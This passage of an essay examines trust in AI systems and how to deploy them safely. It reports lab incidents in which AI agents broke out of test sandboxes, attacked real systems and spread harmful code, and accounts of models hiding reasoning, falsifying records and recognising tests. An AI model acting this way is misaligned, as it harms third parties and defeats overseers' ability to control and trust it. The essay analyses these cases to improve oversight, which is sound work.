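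The public learned of the incidents in stages. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular says it told the four laboratories in late July, but Google disclosed its case only in September, seven weeks after the first disclosure. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google had until then been one of the few AI laboratories without a publicly known security lapse. A comparison of the companies' public safety records in August would therefore have missed Google's incident.

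Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute have argued that the best way to test some models' hacking ability may be to give the models controlled internet access. That would make the tests more realistic, but engineers could no longer rely on isolation and would need other controls that they had tested just as carefully.

### Was it the set-up or the model?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Claude had been told to attack a target and wrongly informed that everything it could reach was simulated, so it had some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

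The three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real in all four of its runs but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation and released harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

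Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about the newest model's behaviour, but warns that the three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different situation, and one run in which a model stopped is weak evidence of how often it would stop. Opus 4.7's runs are harder to attribute to the set-up alone. Staff who trusted it to hold back after identifying the target as real would have been wrong in all four runs.

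The explanation builders choose affects what they do next. If the fault lay entirely with the set-up, they can correct it and trust the model as much as before. OpenAI called its own agents' actions misaligned, which places at least some of the fault with the models. It also found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one training run, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. This strengthened the habit, even though the company's test environments relied on models not having it.

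### Staff opinion as evidence of safety

Laboratories also use their employees' opinions as evidence of how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model is. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, a threshold in its safety policy. Most of the automated tests could no longer settle the question because the model did so well on them. According to the system card, the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

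Such a survey can reveal problems that few benchmarks measure, because people who work with a model every day see it lose track of a long project or misunderstand what a colleague wants. It would also be a useful warning if several employees thought the model could already do the job.

A unanimous "no" is weaker evidence. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, up to 17% of comparable staff could have disagreed with them, at 95% confidence. The 16 also work for the same company and may have formed their views together. A "yes" could have brought restrictions on a product their employer wanted to release, although there is no evidence that this influenced them. They could also have been mistaken.

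Anthropic could test these opinions by asking for predictions that it can check. For example, it might give each person twenty research tasks and ask which ones the model will finish alone within a week. If someone's predictions proved accurate, their view on the larger question would deserve more weight.

Anthropic has also used its own models to rate how far AI leads its research. A model can read far more records than a panel of employees can, but it may make the same kind of mistake throughout. Suppose AI leads 20% of projects, and the rater counts all of these but also wrongly counts one in ten of the others. Its estimate will be 28%, and rating more projects will not bring it closer to 20%. A trend is more reliable than a single figure if the rater stays the same, but replacing the rater with a newer model could change the figure even if the research has not changed.

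METR's trouble with its AI analysts is a practical reason for caution about the model's ratings. People could rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing the model's answers, to show how often they and the model disagree. Both sets of ratings would show how much of the work people still lead, but neither would measure safety directly. Staff would have to judge separately whether those people are checking the work well.

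### A withheld release

Developers' doubts about a model can also stop its release. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks in the company's own tests.

OpenAI made the opposite decision to the triage engineer's. It had a nearly finished product and a commercial reason to release it, but it acted on an unwelcome test result. Outsiders don't know how often the model exceeded its instructions or what rate OpenAI would have accepted, so they can't tell whether the decision was cautious or unavoidable. After the Hugging Face breach, a release that went wrong would also have been unusually damaging for the company. The decision is better evidence of how much risk OpenAI would accept than of how much its engineers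 trusted the model.

Withholding a model from release protects customers from it, but staff may keep using it. The model behind the attack on Hugging Face was never intended for release.

### Anonymous warnings from staff

On 24 November 2026, Axios published the broadest account so far of doubts inside the laboratories, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests.

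One researcher worried that if models become smarter than the people checking them, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Sources also claimed that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading versions of it. If so, monitors that read a model's reasoning would be much less useful to staff. Testing is also difficult because models may recognise when they are being tested.

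The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed. Others doubted this and argued that companies should stop training new models. Another suggestion was that companies keep their most powerful models internal and sell only limited access to what they can do.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", a view the Hugging Face breach supports. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back models even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

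These replies do not directly contradict the sources, because a company can adopt stricter rules that many of its employees still consider inadequate. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first. However, people on a research team may find it hard to see what executives know or have already declined to release.

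The article's count of "more than two dozen" sources shows that the concern extends beyond one or two people, but not what share of staff hold it. The two companies employ thousands of people, some of the sources were from outside them, and worried employees are more likely to speak to a reporter. Axios's headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", which goes further than what some sources said, since they thought the problem could be fixed.

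Anonymity also hides how much each source knows. A source "familiar with" the debate could be an engineer who has tested an unreleased model for weeks or a colleague who has only heard about it. But employees who speak openly risk their jobs, so requiring names would probably have excluded the best-informed sources first. Employees who own shares in their company have a financial reason to keep quiet, which makes their warnings somewhat more credible, although a frightening account of a model's power could also be good advertising for it.

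The specific claims are easier to assess than the overall mood because there is other evidence on some of them. The sources said that training teaches models to cheat for rewards, and OpenAI's August report describes this happening. METR's findings partly support the claim about concealment. It found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records it evaluated, but it found no large-scale falsification. The claim that nobody can control the newest models has the least public evidence behind it, because only the companies have tested them.

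Some senior staff have expressed similar worries under their own names. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads its work on making models behave as intended, warned that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, quoting chief executive Dario Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier. He put his reputation behind the warning, but he was also supporting his employer's public position.

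Trust among some builders has probably fallen, but that does not show whether it was too high before or is too low now. The incidents suggest that staff had trusted their test environments too much. Outsiders would need the internal test results to know whether the doubts about the unreleased models are justified.

### California's lawsuit

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also alleged that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, ITPro reports. The court has not yet tested these claims.

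ITPro's article includes no direct reply from OpenAI to the suit, but reports that the company has since announced agreements with four outside assessors, which it linked to its commitments under a White House accord. OpenAI's August account addresses some of the same criticisms. In it, the company accepted that the breach should never have happened and said it had paused some training and moved staff to security and safety work, considerably setting back its research. Bonta could answer that all of this came after the breach.

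The number 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what California counts as an incident. Anthropic's six runs were counted as three incidents because four of them affected the same organisation, so counting each run separately would have doubled the total. Eighty serious break-ins would be alarming, but if agents had tried something forbidden and failed each time, the safeguards might have been working.

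The allegation about culture depends on what people at OpenAI knew and why they acted as they did. According to OpenAI, on-call staff let a test continue and leaders did not understand what the agents were doing. An honest mistake could explain this, but so could a workplace where stopping a test was unwelcome. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents. Messages from around 27 June could show whether anyone wanted to stop the test but was discouraged.

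## What professional ethics asks of builders and validators

In 1999, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted a joint *Code of Ethics*. Under clause 1.03, software engineers should approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe, meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests. The code covers people who test and certify software, and their managers, as well as those who write it.

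The software engineering code of ethics begins with engineers' duties to the public, although an earlier draft began with their duties to the product. In *Computer Society and ACM Approve Software Engineering Code of Ethics*, Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson call the public's health and safety the final arbiter in all decisions. An engineer therefore owes the most to people who never hired her, such as a hospital's patients.

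### Sincere belief and well-founded belief

In 1877 the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is sound but puts the doubts aside by reminding himself that it has survived many voyages. He sends it to sea full of emigrants without an inspection, and it sinks. Clifford held the owner responsible for the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

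Suppose the engineer who wrote the triage system's display screen has to sign the release form. She is confident in the model because the lead engineer is excellent and the overall test score is high. But she hasn't seen the results for children, and doesn't know whether anyone tested what happens when the temperature feed fails. Her belief is sincere and might be true, but it isn't well-founded, because she would have the same evidence even if the model did badly with septic children.

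Clause 1.03 requires what Baltes and colleagues call justified trust. An engineer who approves a good model on a hunch breaks the rule, but one who approves a bad model after carefully checking evidence that looked sound does not, because compliance depends on what the engineer could have known at the time.

She doesn't have to repeat every test herself. On a reasonable reading, she can rely on a colleague's account if she knows what the tests covered and left out, who ran them, and how often the model failed. She could also sign a narrower statement, that the screen correctly displays whatever ranking the model produces. The IEEE Computer Society code supports this, because under it engineers should endorse only documents that they supervised or that fall within their competence.

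"Safe" is harder to interpret, because the code attaches no number to it. Three hundred tests without a failure might be enough for a spelling checker but not for a triage model. A strict reading might forbid anyone to approve a large language model for dangerous work, since a model that recognises tests may behave differently in use. A more lenient reading would let an engineer approve the model for a particular use with particular safeguards. The code leaves the choice between these readings to the engineer's judgement, which overtrust distorts.

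The code puts the burden of proof on those who want to release a system. An engineer may approve it only if she has a well-founded belief that it is safe, but she needs only a reasonable belief in an actual or potential danger to report that danger. If she has neither belief, she shouldn't approve the system, even though this sometimes delays a useful one.

### Evaluation, competence and danger

Machine learning was in wide use by the time the ACM (2018) updated its code for the first time since 1992. The *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* calls for thorough evaluations of computer systems and their risks, with "extraordinary care" over machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, those responsible should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. Under this rule, the triage team would have to evaluate the model again after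 release, such as when winter infections arrive or the hospital changes its record software.

Professionals must also tell their employer or client if they lack the expertise for a task. Few of the people Kaur and colleagues surveyed understood the charts they were reading, so many would have had to disclose this. But people who misunderstand a chart usually think they understand it, so they can easily break this duty without noticing.

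The ACM code requires professionals to report any sign of a risk that might cause harm. If leaders don't act, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". But misguided reports can also do harm, so the code tells professionals to assess the situation carefully first. They may disclose confidential information that is evidence of a breach of the law, the organisation's rules or the code, but only to appropriate authorities.

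Neither body can do much to enforce these duties. The ACM can discipline its members, but a developer can spend a whole career without joining. The joint code of 1999 forbids managers to punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns, but managers who break this rule may never have read the code.

### Do codes change decisions?

In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was built on the ACM code and saw a short version of it, with a link to the rest. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, most adapted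 from questions developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an official emissions test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics (43%) were willing to write test-evading software, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38%).

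With groups this small, those figures are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall in willingness to a 24-point rise, so the code might have had a moderate effect that the study missed. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, which made the difference between the groups smaller. And participants were predicting their own behaviour at an imaginary company, where refusing had no real consequences. McNamara and colleagues cite eight earlier studies in other fields; six found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two found no effect. Reading a code once seems to have little effect on developers' decisions. A code that managers teach, discuss and enforce might do more, but this experiment didn't test one.

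A news story may have worked better than a list of principles because, unlike the list, it shows where a decision leads. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had been. But the study didn't assign students to learn about the scandal, so perhaps those who follow such news are more scrupulous to begin with.

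*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) similarly argues that ethical codes are poorly suited to guiding engineers, who seldom have training in ethics. It proposes that teams deliberate about ethical questions while they develop the software. The triage team could do this when it decides whether to drop the second nurse. The team would be discussing a particular safeguard and particular patients, and could still change its mind.

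Developers often overlook the ethical decisions in their work, but many evidently see a problem and build the feature anyway. In interviews with 40 developers, *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) found that they had some authority to intervene on ethical grounds but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they made. Miklian and Hoelscher's *A New Digital Divide?* (2025) surveyed 421 San Francisco Bay Area developers and found that 78% agreed that technology's creators can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as civil liberties. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), over half of the same developers regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% would implement a feature that restricted certain freedoms.

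### What engineers do with their doubts

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They received 115 survey responses in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The study shows in detail what happened after engineers had such concerns, but it can't show how common the concerns are, because people with a story to tell were more likely to answer.

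Concerns about ordinary bugs were the easiest to resolve. One engineer reported a fault in software that simulated construction cranes, and the company investigated enthusiastically because several recent crane accidents had made everyone nervous. The same engineer also worked on a system that rounded off the locations of houses, which could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He suggested that it answer "maybe" for houses near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

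Some engineers got what they wanted by giving a reason other than their real one. A researcher who was worried about surveillance persuaded his managers to drop a project on identifying faces by telling them the team was too small for it. This stopped the project, but left the managers with no reason to refuse a similar one once they had hired more people.

Others refused openly. One engineer thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients, and told his manager he wouldn't do it, even if he was written up or fired. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. A few refused in secret, by doing the work slowly or badly. An engineer who disliked a tool for getting past spam filters deliberately built it badly. Such sabotage may be harmless in a spam tool, but it would be reckless in a safety-critical system, because a validator who doesn't know about it may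 approve the result.

Declining or quitting a project had mixed effects. One contractor turned down a job, and the company hired someone else. He felt afterwards that it would have been more ethical to take the contract and do the work badly. In another case, the client cancelled the project after the engineer quit.

The risk of losing their income most often stopped people from speaking up. Some had families to support, and others were on work visas, which in the United States usually give a dismissed employee up to 60 days to find a new employer or leave. Hostile managers discouraged people from raising concerns, but so did friendly ones, because accusing a pleasant boss felt awkward. Widder and colleagues conclude that training engineers to spot ethical problems isn't enough if they lack the power to get them fixed.

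A company can overestimate how much its staff trust a system if it relies on their sign-offs. If the hospital's display engineer doubts the triage model but signs because she needs her visa, her manager will count her as one more person who trusts it.

### Should AI engineers need a licence?

In the United States, a licensed engineer must sign and seal the plans for a public bridge, and can lose their licence for approving bad plans. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma has proposed licences for engineers who build commercial AI products. The best argument for this is that licensing would give engineers with doubts some of the power that Widder and colleagues found they lacked. A company can easily replace an employee who refuses to sign, but this would be harder if the law required a licensed engineer's signature and every qualified replacement faced the same penalty for signing carelessly.

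A licence could also guarantee a minimum of competence, and it would give builders more to lose. The triage team's lead engineer risked a few weeks of rework if the model failed. If she had also risked her career, she might have kept the silent run.

Opponents of licensing reply that nobody knows what the exam should contain. In 1999, the ACM's governing council called it premature to license engineers who built ordinary software. A bridge engineer can learn how much load a steel beam will bear, but AI engineers have no comparable body of knowledge about how much testing makes a language model safe. Methods also go out of date quickly, so an engineer who qualified a few years ago might have learned nothing about models that can recognise when they are being tested.

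The American body that sets engineering exams offered one in software engineering from 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The low number is better evidence of demand than of knowledge, since most software engineers could work without a licence and had little reason to sit the exam.

A personal signature can also shift blame away from the people who made the important decisions. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. An executive who sets an impossible deadline might similarly be glad to have a licensed engineer's name on the form. A signature also gives little assurance if the signer depends on the company, as with the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator on the 737 MAX.

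Another difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of *many hands*, is that when many people each contribute a little to a harm, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. When the triage team builds on other companies' models, nobody in the supply chain has seen all the evidence, so nobody could honestly sign for the whole system.

Many engineers work on a bridge too, and they divide the responsibility by signing for separate parts. The approach would work for AI where the parts have clear limits. An engineer could sign that the software never fills in a missing temperature without warning the nurse, because the engineer can check that, but couldn't sign in the same way for everything a language model might write. Licensing everyone who works on AI therefore looks premature. The case is much stronger for licensing the validators who approve AI for uses such as medicine,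 where regulators already say what evidence they expect.

### Ways to report a danger

An engineer who holds no licence can still report what she knows. Under both codes, she should start inside the organisation, normally with the people involved, and go to the authorities if that is impossible or fails. McNamara and colleagues recount that engineers at Volkswagen objected to the cheating software, but only to management.

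Going further has often been risky for staff at AI laboratories. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it would stop. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal.

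The signatories asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

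Legislators have since acted on part of this.

| | Whom it protects | What they can report | Where they can report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026** | Employees of developers of the most powerful models whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act |
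| **EU whistleblower directive** | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act from August 2026 | The employer or the authorities; the public in limited cases |
| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill** | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Breaches of federal law involving AI, certain security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The employer, federal regulators or Congress |

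California's law also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give anyone who reports a danger monthly updates on what they have done about it. But the law defines a "catastrophic" risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A fault that harms one patient at a time would not qualify, however many patients it harmed in total. A researcher who trains models and comes across a danger by chance might not count as a protected employee.

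The European directive covers more people, but it generally protects them only when they report a breach of law. The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps by protecting reports of serious danger even when the danger breaks no rule. Until Congress passes such a law, an engineer's protection depends heavily on where she works.

Even good laws mostly help after an employer has retaliated. If an engineer has 60 days to find a new job, a court ruling in her favour two years later does little for her.

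Joint statements offer another kind of protection, because a company can't easily dismiss hundreds of people at once. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) catalogues 150 collective actions by technology workers and argues that such action can check a company's drive for growth or profit. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* at its launch in July 2026, compared with the 13 people behind the 2024 letter. Their signatures are far better evidence of how widely staff share a concern than the two dozen or so sources in the later Axios report. They are less useful for judging whether the concern is correct, because the signatories, like those sources, may differ widely in how much they know first-hand.

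### When staff are mistaken or the secret is legitimate

Employees who raise an alarm may be wrong. Each sees only part of a project and may not know that another team has already fixed the fault. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 projects have a hidden, serious danger, and staff report 16 of these along with 98 of the 980 sound projects. Only 16 of the 114 reports, or 14%, would be correct.

A report need only start an inquiry. If every report stopped a release, staff would delay 98 sound products to catch 16 dangerous ones. With inquiries, investigators would examine 114 projects instead of 1,000 and find four fifths of the dangers, which is worthwhile if an inquiry takes a few days. This is also why whistleblower laws generally protect people who had reasonable grounds for their belief, even if it proves wrong. Otherwise, an engineer who was 60% sure of a danger would have good reason to keep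 quiet.

Staff may also differ from the public in how much risk they think is acceptable. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) finds that AI developers' values diverge significantly from the public's. An employee who leaks documents to stop a project might therefore be imposing a minority's view. But the executives who want to proceed don't represent the public either, and they can act without leaking anything. Employees can contribute most by providing facts, such as how often a model broke out of its test environment. Regulators and courts can then decide whether the risk is acceptable.

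The objection about secrecy is more serious, because some secrets protect the public. A full account of how agents escaped a sandbox could help someone else's agents escape, and the triage team's test records contain details of real children's illnesses. Engineers can give such material to a regulator instead of a newspaper, as the ACM code recommends. This works only if the regulator has staff who can understand a technical report and the authority to act on it. Where that fails, EU law allows people to go public in some cases, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

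An engineer can go public without publishing everything. If the display engineer's managers and the regulator both ignored her, she could reveal that nobody had tested the model with the temperature feed disconnected. That would tell a doctor enough to demand the test, without exposing patients' records or the model's code.

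## Deployment practices that do not rest on the builder's confidence

If the display engineer must either sign a form she doubts or go public, the hospital has planned the model's release badly. It could have decided in advance who would check the model, what results would delay the release and how many patients the model would rank at first. Older industries have used such arrangements for decades so that safety doesn't depend on whether the builders are right about their own work.

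### Independent checks

The most familiar practice is to have someone other than the builder check the system. This guards against the overtrust that can come from building a system, and against pressure from a manager who wants it finished.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, requires the assessor to be more independent of the builder when more depends on the system. At the lowest of its four levels, where the system may fail dangerously up to once in 100,000 hours, the assessor can be another person in the same department. At the highest, where the limit is once in 100 million hours, the assessor must come from a separate organisation. The two middle levels each have a stricter and a looser option, and the stricter one applies if the design is novel or complex, as it would be for most AI systems.

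ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, also grades independence. Depending on the grade, the assessor must be a different person, someone who reports to a different boss, or someone from a department with separate management, resources and release authority. The strictest grade applies to the final assessment of the most hazardous functions. It also applies to the review of every hazard analysis, because that analysis determines how strictly the team must treat everything else. Such a reviewer might still have missed the triage model's temperature feed, but would have gained nothing by leaving it off the list.

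American bank regulators use the term *effective challenge*, which they introduced in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April but keeps the idea that objective experts should criticise a model throughout its life. These experts need enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective and, unlike the display engineer who had doubts, enough standing in the organisation to get it changed.

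In other respects the new guidance requires little. Supervisors will not criticize banks merely for ignoring it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents for now because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", whereas IEC 61508 treats novelty as a reason for more independence. The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical model for scoring loan applicants but not an agent that handles the applications. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes it for leaving bankers to sort out agents for themselves.

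### When independent checkers make the same mistake

Two checkers can work for different organisations and still miss the same faults. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this with programs instead of people. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each program on a million inputs. The average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent.

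Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones. The same can happen with reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults will get past both. But suppose nine tenths of faults are easy, and each reviewer misses 5% of those, while one tenth are hard, and each misses 55% of those. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, but even if their misses are independent within each group, 3.25% of faults will get past both, more than three times as many as before.

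The second reviewer is still worth having, since 3.25% is much better than 10%. But Knight and Leveson's result is a reason not to estimate the combined error rate by multiplying the two reviewers' rates together. It also suggests choosing a second reviewer who works differently. If the first has read the triage code, the second could perhaps test how the system behaves when parts of it are disconnected.

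Reviewer independence may be a bigger concern with AI than with people, because developers train many models on similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A company that has one model check another's code may therefore get a much weaker check than an independent reviewer would provide.

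### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments. Each has a claim about safety, evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. An engineer who feels sure of a model has to write down why, so that others can inspect the reasoning and disagree with a particular step.

Suppose the triage team claims that a missing temperature will never delay a feverish child's treatment. The team's argument depends on three smaller claims: the software will detect the gap, it will warn the nurse, and the nurse will then take the temperature by hand.

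| Smaller claim | Evidence | What a critic might ask |
|---|---|---|
| **The software notices a missing temperature** | Engineers disconnected the feed 200 times, and the software noticed every time | What if a faulty feed keeps sending an old reading instead of nothing? |
| **The nurse sees the warning** | In a simulated shift, 19 of 20 nurses saw it within two minutes | Did they know what the simulation was testing? |
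| **The nurse then takes the temperature** | A written procedure and training records | Does anyone follow the procedure with twenty people waiting? |

Even without the critic, the table shows that "never" is too strong a claim, because one nurse in twenty missed the warning. The team could weaken the claim or add a safeguard, such as keeping every child without a recorded temperature in the third triage level or above until someone measures it. Even after 200 clean tests, the system could still be missing up to 1.5% of gaps, and all 200 tested the same kind of fault.

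*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that companies building the most advanced models should be able to explain in this way why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. But an author who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Leveson made this objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification, and suggested that analysts instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. She also complained that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or instructions but no data on whether safety cases worked.

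In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently led work on a safety case for the fleet. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a British inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed key dangers, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, supported the work when it should not have. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind authors to look for risks.

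A common remedy is to assign a critic to attack the argument, but the critic has to be able to win it. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that groups came up with more solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone was told to play devil's advocate. The triage team would do better to ask the display engineer, who already has doubts, than to ask a colleague who likes the model to pretend to disagree.

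In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before large training runs could continue. Developers would then have to argue for safety well before release, which makes sense after the Hugging Face breach, since most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. They would have to argue, for example, that agents in training cannot leave their sandbox. But every day that a large run stands idle is expensive, so whoever writes the case will be under pressure to finish it. The proposal is too new for anyone to know whether a weak safety case would keep a run stopped.

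### Rules made before the results

The data scientists at DeepNetwork decided that a score of 30% was acceptable after seeing their model score 30%. A team can avoid this by writing down its release threshold before testing. The triage team might agree in September to delay the release if the model ranks more than 2 of 200 septic children too low. If the model ranks 5 too low in December, the team can still argue that this is a good result, but it will have to argue openly for changing the rule.

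Medicine offers some evidence that such rules matter. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers didn't have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, only 2 did. Treatments and trials had also changed in other ways, so registration may not explain the whole difference. But a researcher who can choose the main outcome afterwards has more chances to find a success.

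A threshold also has to account for repeated attempts. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests in a set. If the team adjusts the model after each failed attempt without lowering its failure rate, and retests it on 300 fresh cases, the model has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The team should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance, or at least report all of them.

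*Stop rules* apply the same idea to work already under way. They specify which event halts a test or training run and who can restart it. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dismissing severe alerts is one example. Such rules help most at night, when the person on call would otherwise have to justify stopping an expensive run.

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that include such commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions for halting development or deployment if a company's safeguards are inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks against many criteria, and the median company got 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the industry would have got 54%. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the best available practice scored 75% and the median company 20%. Companies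 could probably close that gap soonest, because other industries have already worked out how to govern risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that newer, fuller frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision-making authority.

A promise that only the company can enforce still depends on the company's confidence in itself, because the company can change it. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a pause by one laboratory may only let a less careful one overtake it. But the old pledge was most likely to matter when keeping it would hurt the company, and the new version exempts those circumstances. The Future of Life Institute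 has urged Anthropic to reverse changes in that version of its policy.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a team gives the system to a few users first and adds more only if it meets agreed conditions. This limits the damage from overtrust and provides evidence from real users, which no test can. It also helps with undertrust, because a cautious hospital that would refuse the triage model in ten departments might accept it in one.

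In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once rather than in stages, and by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. In its review, the company said it had relied on the success of earlier updates and on its trust in an automated checker, which had a bug. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, but not this kind of update. If it had first sent the update to 1% of those computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, probably enough for someone to notice.

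Many AI failures are rarer than computer crashes and slower to appear, so the first stage has to be long enough to catch them. If the triage model endangers one patient in 1,000, a trial on 500 patients has only a 39% chance of including such a case, while a trial on 3,000 has a 95% chance. The trial must also last until doctors know how sick those patients really were. Because a trial on 3,000 patients will endanger three of them on average, a silent run, which endangers nobody, should come first.

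Staged release works only if someone monitors how the model behaves. OpenAI reports that limited, monitored use inside the company revealed unwanted behaviour in a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company's existing evaluations, some of them designed for models that work for shorter periods, had missed the behaviour. OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations. Although OpenAI chose to publish this example, it does show that monitored use can reveal problems that testing misses.

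The monitoring needs checking too. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

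### OpenAI's four assessors

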